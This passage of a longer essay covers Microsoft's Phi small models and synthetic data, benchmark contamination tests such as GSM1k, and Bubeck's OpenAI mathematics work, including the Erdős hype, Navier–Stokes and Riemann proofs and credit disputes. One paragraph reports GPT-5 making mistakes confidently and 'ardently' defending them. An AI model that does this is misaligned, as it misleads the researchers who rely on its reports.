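phi-4, from December 2024, also had 14 billion parameters, but over half of its training consisted of synthetic text or rewritten web pages. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, gave a good reason why such text might be easier to learn from. A person often writes a solution with the answer at the top, having worked it out elsewhere. A network that learns by predicting the next word then has to guess the answer before it sees any of the working. This is the same difficulty GPT-4 had when it named a digit to change before trying any. A model writes its solutions from beginning to end, so each step follows from the ones before.

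phi-4 beat its own teacher, GPT-4o, on two benchmarks, with 56% against 51% on graduate-level science questions and 80% against 75% on competition mathematics. It could do this partly because the team checked the teacher's work, by running its code and by taking the majority answer from several attempts. They also looked for the words on which a solution turned. If t₁, …, tᵢ are the tokens written so far, the effect of the latest one is

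p(success | t₁, …, tᵢ) − p(success | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

To estimate these probabilities, they had a model finish the solution many times from each point and compared the results with the known answer. They then trained phi-4 to prefer tokens that sharply raised the chance of success over tokens that lowered it. The known answers gave phi-4 information it could not have got by copying GPT-4o.

Phi-4 scored lower than GPT-4o on the other eleven benchmarks. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it scored 3% and GPT-4o scored 39%. The team's experiments suggest that synthetic data was partly responsible. A 13-billion-parameter model trained only on synthetic data scored 12 points higher than the previous generation on HumanEval but 15 points lower on TriviaQA, and models trained this way made up more facts. Abdin and colleagues also found that phi-4 learned substantially more from questions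 written by people than from synthetic ones.

Researchers have continued to study synthetic training data. *BeyondWeb* (2025) examined its use in training runs of trillions of tokens, and *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) reported that synthetic textbooks work better when organised as whole books.

### New school mathematics problems

The contamination dispute resumed with phi-1.5. In a blog post on the model, Maini described examples from the researcher Susan Zhang, in which phi-1.5 solved mathematics problems flawlessly in the benchmark's own format but made mistakes when she changed the format slightly. She took this as a sign of memorisation and called on Microsoft to release the training data. Microsoft had published the models but withheld details of how it made phi-1's synthetic data "for proprietary reasons", so outsiders had to rely on testing the models.

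Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI did this on a larger scale in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, in the style of GSM8K and without help from language models. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. People also solved the new problems at about the same rate as the old ones. A model that does clearly worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K has therefore probably been fitted too closely to the old test (overfitting).

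| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k |
|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 32.4% | 27.4% |
| phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% |
| Phi-3-mini (short-context version) | 78.8% | 74.8% |
| Llama 2-70B | 55.2% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% |

Every Phi model in the study did worse on the new problems, by 1 to 6 points. With a different prompt, most of the gaps shrank, and one version of Phi-3 did slightly better on the new set. Leaked questions are only one possible cause. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that developers can also overfit by collecting data that resembles a benchmark, or by choosing the version of a model that scores best on it. Phi-1's exercises roughly fit the first description.

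So Susan Zhang's suspicion was partly right, but phi-2 had not simply memorised the answers, because it solved half of a set of problems it could never have seen. Without overfitting, it would have narrowly lost to Llama 2-70B instead of narrowly beating it. But phi-2 still performed almost as well as a model about 25 times its size, which was the more important part of Microsoft's claim.

The team itself tested the finished phi-4 on the November 2024 papers of the AMC, the American competitions that lead to the Mathematical Olympiad. Those competitions took place after the team had collected the training data, so memorisation can't explain why phi-4 outscored much larger models. But the result is again in mathematics, one of the subjects the team had trained the model for most carefully.

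### What Phi implies about GPT-4

Bubeck proposed that GPT-4 had become intelligent because only intelligence could make sense of such large and varied data. Three months later, his own group had a tiny model, trained on a small, tidy dataset, that wrote Python about as well as GPT-3.5 on a standard test. At first sight, this result counts against his hypothesis.

The Phi results are weaker evidence that good data can replace size than they seem, because GPT-3.5 wrote the textbooks and exercises, GPT-4 chose which code to keep, and both models had already learned from an enormous amount of text. Phi shows that a much smaller model can learn some of what a large model can do, at low cost, if the large model prepares the training data. It doesn't show that anyone could have reached that point without first building the large model. The filtering step in phi-1 is the cleanest evidence for the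 effect of data quality alone, since people had written all the code. Filtering raised the small version's score from 12% to 18%, a real but modest gain compared with the effect of the exercises.

The abilities that did fit in a small model were also narrow. phi-1 got substantially worse when a prompt contained grammatical mistakes, and phi-4 answered very few of SimpleQA's questions correctly. The case for "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 rested on the range of things it could do, which the Phi models lacked. If a model as narrow as phi-1 can match GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, a high score there is weak evidence of general intelligence. That supports Bubeck's distrust of benchmarks, but most of the evidence for the Phi models' abilities comes from benchmarks.

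## Has Bubeck's work at OpenAI borne out his claims about mathematics?

Bubeck told Microsoft Research in the March 2023 podcast that if a model proved theorems that people did not know how to prove, there would be "just no ambiguity" about whether it was intelligent. GPT-4 could not do this, but he thought it "plausible" that a later system would.

This test avoids the main weaknesses of the "Sparks" experiments. A model cannot have memorised a proof that nobody has written, and mathematicians can check a proof without agreeing on what intelligence is. But Bubeck did not specify how much help a person could give the model. He also did not specify how hard the theorem had to be, and some problems are open only because few people have tried them.

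Fortune reported in October 2024 that Bubeck was leaving Microsoft, where he had been overseeing small language models, to join OpenAI. Microsoft said he planned to work on OpenAI's goal of reaching AGI, which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By September 2026 he was leading OpenAI's mathematics team, according to Scientific American.

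### A result in convex optimization

On 20 August 2025, Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro a recent paper from his old field and asked it to improve the main theorem. The paper was about gradient descent, the most basic method for finding the lowest point of a function f. From a point xₙ, you move downhill to

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − η∇f(xₙ),

where ∇f(xₙ) is the slope at xₙ and η is the step size. Suppose that f is convex (bowl-shaped) and that L is the fastest rate at which its slope can change. Mathematicians have long known that the method is sure to reach the bottom if η is less than 2/L.

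The paper addressed the new question of whether the curve of heights f(xₙ), plotted after each step, is also convex, meaning that each drop is no larger than the one before. If it isn't, progress can seem to stall just before a sharp fall, so it is hard to know when to stop.

For an example, take f(x) = x²/2 up to x = 1 and f(x) = x − ½ beyond it. Here L is 1, so any step size below 2 will reach the bottom. Starting from x = −2, two step sizes give:

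| Step size | Points visited | Heights | Drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −2, 1, −0.5 | 2, 0.5, 0.125 | 1.5, then 0.375 |
| 1.9 | −2, 1.8, −0.1 | 2, 1.3, 0.005 | 0.7, then 1.295 |

With the larger step, the second drop is bigger than the first, so the curve is not convex.

The first version of the paper proved that the curve is always convex for step sizes up to 1/L and can fail to be convex above 1.75/L, but it left the cases in between open. GPT-5 Pro reasoned for about 17 minutes and proved that the curve is convex up to 1.5/L.

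Its proof compares two consecutive drops, Dₖ and Dₖ₊₁. Write gₖ for the slope at xₖ and Δₖ for the change in slope, gₖ₊₁ − gₖ. Standard inequalities for convex functions give a lower limit for the first drop and an upper limit for the second. Subtracting them gives

Dₖ − Dₖ₊₁ ≥ −η⟨gₖ, Δₖ⟩ + (1/(2L) − η)‖Δₖ‖²,

where ⟨gₖ, Δₖ⟩ is the inner product of the two vectors. By another standard inequality, the first term on the right is at least ‖Δₖ‖²/L, and so

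Dₖ − Dₖ₊₁ ≥ (3/(2L) − η)‖Δₖ‖².

A squared length cannot be negative, so the drops never grow as long as η is at most 1.5/L.

The paper's second version had already improved on GPT-5's result by proving that the curve is convex up to 1.75/L, which is the best possible result. Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) described the experiment in full in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*. Bubeck checked GPT-5's proof and read the model's reasoning to make sure it had not searched the web for the newer version. GPT-5's argument was also quite different from the human one, which weighted several inequalities so that certain terms cancelled.

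GPT-5 Pro had found a new proof, but its result was weaker than one already known, and it had not passed the 2023 test. Bubeck called the experiment a "warm-up". He estimated that some experts could have made the same improvement in hours and most would have needed a few days. He also wrote that this was the first paper he had tried, which makes it less likely that he picked one success from many failures.

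### The Erdős problems

Two months later, OpenAI staff appeared to announce that GPT-5 had passed. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists many of them as open or solved. On 11 October 2025, Bubeck posted on X that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search". He wrote that it had "solved" problem 339 by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier.

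eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) traced how the claim grew. Mark Sellke, Bubeck's co-author on the proof about network size, wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that it had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, all of them open for decades.

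Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". His website lists a problem as open whenever he himself does not know of a paper that solves it, and GPT-5 had found papers he did not know about. Weil deleted his post.

Bubeck had also posted about the problems that Friday, and about 100,000 people saw the post. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Erdosgate*, took it as a claim that GPT-5 had solved a batch of unsolved problems. Bubeck deleted it the next day and said people had misunderstood him. In a longer reply, he regretted the "unnecessary confusion" and explained that he was excited about how well GPT-5 could search existing knowledge, not about AI systems "discovering new results on their own". He said he had meant "solved" on 11 October as "tongue-in-cheek", but now saw that the moment called for "a more serious tone".

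Marcus wrote that he knew nobody who believed this. But Bubeck's defence is good for the first post, because he had stated there that the solution was 20 years old. It is weaker for the Friday post, because he already knew by then that GPT-5 had been finding old papers. An expert in his position could have predicted how people would read it.

The searches were useful, since Bloom knew the problems better than almost anyone and had still missed the papers. It is also easy to mistake a settled problem for an open one. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price believed at Christmas 2025 that GPT-5.2 had solved problem 333. Within hours, another user of Bloom's site pointed out that Erdős had dealt with it himself in 1977.

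### The first new theorems

The November 2025 paper by Bubeck and his colleagues contained four new mathematical results obtained with GPT-5. He co-wrote the sections on two of them, one about counting small patterns inside trees (networks without loops) and one about networks that change over time. They are theorems nobody had proved before, so they meet the 2023 test as he worded it. He and his colleagues called these results "modest in scope but profound in implication".

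GPT-5 had expert help with this research, and one of the paper's physics examples shows how much that help could matter. The physicist Alexandru Lupsasca had recently worked out the symmetries of an equation describing waves around a rotating black hole. When he asked GPT-5 Pro for them, it wrongly answered after five minutes that there were none beyond trivial ones. In a new session, he first gave it the much easier version of the problem in flat space, then asked the original question again, and it found all the symmetries. Someone who did not know which easier problem to try might have accepted the first answer. The paper also warned that GPT-5 could make mistakes confidently and "ardently defend them".

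In January 2026, Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Erdős problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. Neither was a professional mathematician, and Price said he could not check the solutions he got from the models. That makes it harder to argue that the ideas came from them rather than from the model.

The first AI proof of historical importance came from an unreleased OpenAI model on 20 May 2026. It disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about the unit-distance problem, in which you place n points on a plane and try to make as many pairs as possible exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the number of such pairs could grow only slightly faster than n, and most mathematicians believed him. The model found arrangements that exceed this limit, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied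 to the problem.

Tim Gowers, a mathematician at Cambridge and the Collège de France, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted it. Gowers had contributed to the GPT-5 paper with Bubeck. Later work by other mathematicians is better evidence of the proof's value than praise. Within weeks, others had improved the result. Bloom, who had corrected OpenAI in October, joined three others in using related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture.

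The original proof listed its author as "OpenAI". In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which announced its next major results on 1 August, OpenAI argued that claiming human authorship for a proof that came entirely from an AI system would misrepresent how people had contributed. This policy is reasonable, but it leaves Bubeck without individual credit for the May or August results, though he can take some credit as a leader of OpenAI's mathematical work.

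The August results came from an internal version of a model named Astra. One concerned a type of Ramsey number. Suppose you join every pair of points in a set with a line and give each line one of k colours. This Ramsey number is the smallest number of points that guarantees a triangle with all three sides the same colour. For two colours, it is six. Astra proved that the number grows faster than any exponential as you add colours, which settled another Erdős problem.

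OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost about $2,000, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) took to be the cost per problem. He pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent this much on without success.

### What Lean can check

People prepared the August manuscripts with Astra's help, and Astra then translated each argument into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. Lean rejects a proof unless every step follows from definitions, axioms or results it has already checked, so it can catch an error that a human referee might miss after accepting "it is easy to see that". This is especially useful for work by LLMs, which can write a convincing argument with a mistake in the middle.

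Lean cannot check that someone has entered the right theorem. In 2023, for instance, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa proved that a frictionless fluid can reach infinite speed if a sufficiently irregular force pushes it. The harder question was whether this could happen with a smooth force. If someone left out the word "smooth" in the Lean version of that question, Lean would accept a proof of the easier theorem. A person still has to read the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

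### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

That question about forces was a step towards one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids with friction, and nobody knew whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presents a proof that it need not. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards, becoming longer and thinner, and its speed grows without limit in a finite time while its energy stays finite.

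About 10,000 copies of an internal model, working together as agents, found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean. Bubeck estimated the cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

The agents also relied on a human idea. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way of combining an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. Each flow needed only a smooth force, but the combined force could be irregular. The agents found a way to keep it smooth.

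In a message to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, Bubeck wrote that the model had produced the proof "with very little human input". That seems accurate about the mathematics, since Bubeck said OpenAI's team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, but it is less accurate about how the search was run. OpenAI's staff assigned different versions of the problem to different groups of agents and had some of them try the frictionless case first. When that worked, they moved agents over from other problems, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to share the best insights between groups.

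Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had been working on closely related problems. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, they published a proof that a smooth force can make a frictionless fluid break down. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had adopted their approach after hearing about their progress. He also asked whether the company had used the drafts the pair had put into Codex.

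OpenAI agreed that rumours had motivated its effort, but denied seeing any of the pair's work before they released it. At a press briefing, Bubeck said that OpenAI had not used their prompts or proofs to prompt its models. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that OpenAI's model had solved the frictionless problem by a completely different method, but that its full Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's.

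Even a vague rumour helps, because a company will more readily spend millions of dollars on a problem it thinks can be solved. The question about Codex is harder to settle. OpenAI said that it had not accessed any specific user data to solve the problem. It could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it considered this unlikely. Bubeck had hoped that new theorems would remove all ambiguity, but this solution raises the same doubt about training data that had made him distrust benchmarks in 2023.

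Buckmaster also said that, in private calls, Bubeck had twice asked him to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic, and had threatened Buckmaster's career when he spoke of going public. In TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck denied ever asking to remove Alpöge from his own work. He said that they had been discussing whether Buckmaster might lead a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and that he had said it "would be simpler" if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic. He also said that he had asked why anyone would risk their career over unfounded accusations, and apologised for this "extremely poor choice of words". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported him. TNW could not verify either account of the calls.

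OpenAI acknowledged that Buckmaster and Alpöge had been the first to solve the frictionless problem with a smooth force, and said it did not intend to claim the prize for Navier–Stokes.

### Hundreds of problems at once

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from across mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, summarised the release four days later:

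| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Problems given to the model | About 4,000 |
| Problems with results in the release | 372 |
| Fully solved | 63% of the 372 |
| Solved only in special cases | 27% of the 372 |
| With a complete proof in Lean | 42% of the 372 |
| Proofs withdrawn by 10 October | 3 |
| Proofs that needed repairs | 14 |

This time OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried. The model produced results for about 9% of them and full solutions for about 6%, which are very high rates for major open problems. Only about a fifth of the results were counterexamples, so the model was not just searching for exceptions to conjectures. OpenAI reported in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, far less than the company had used for Navier–Stokes.

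The announcement again named OpenAI as the author and did not credit Bubeck separately. His March 2023 forecast had nevertheless come true many times over. Even if every result without a complete Lean proof turned out to be wrong, more than 150 would remain.

### The Riemann hypothesis

One of the October results was a step towards the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It states that all the zeros of interest have a real part of exactly ½. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. This limits the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes up to 10⁴⁰ to roughly 10³⁵. The full hypothesis would limit it to roughly 10²⁰.

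On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis, developed with Anthropic's model Claude. The credit belongs to them, not to Bubeck or OpenAI. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's.

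Bubeck had used almost this example in 2023, when he imagined GPT-5 proving the Riemann hypothesis in Lean with concepts no human could understand, and wondered, "is that really what we human beings wanted?" Alpöge did try to produce a version people could read. According to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026), it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

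The proof is a little less alien than the one Bubeck imagined, because a person helped to find it and can describe part of the process. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge said he started with an easier version of the question and then directed Claude towards a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He said Claude made a vital suggestion near the end.
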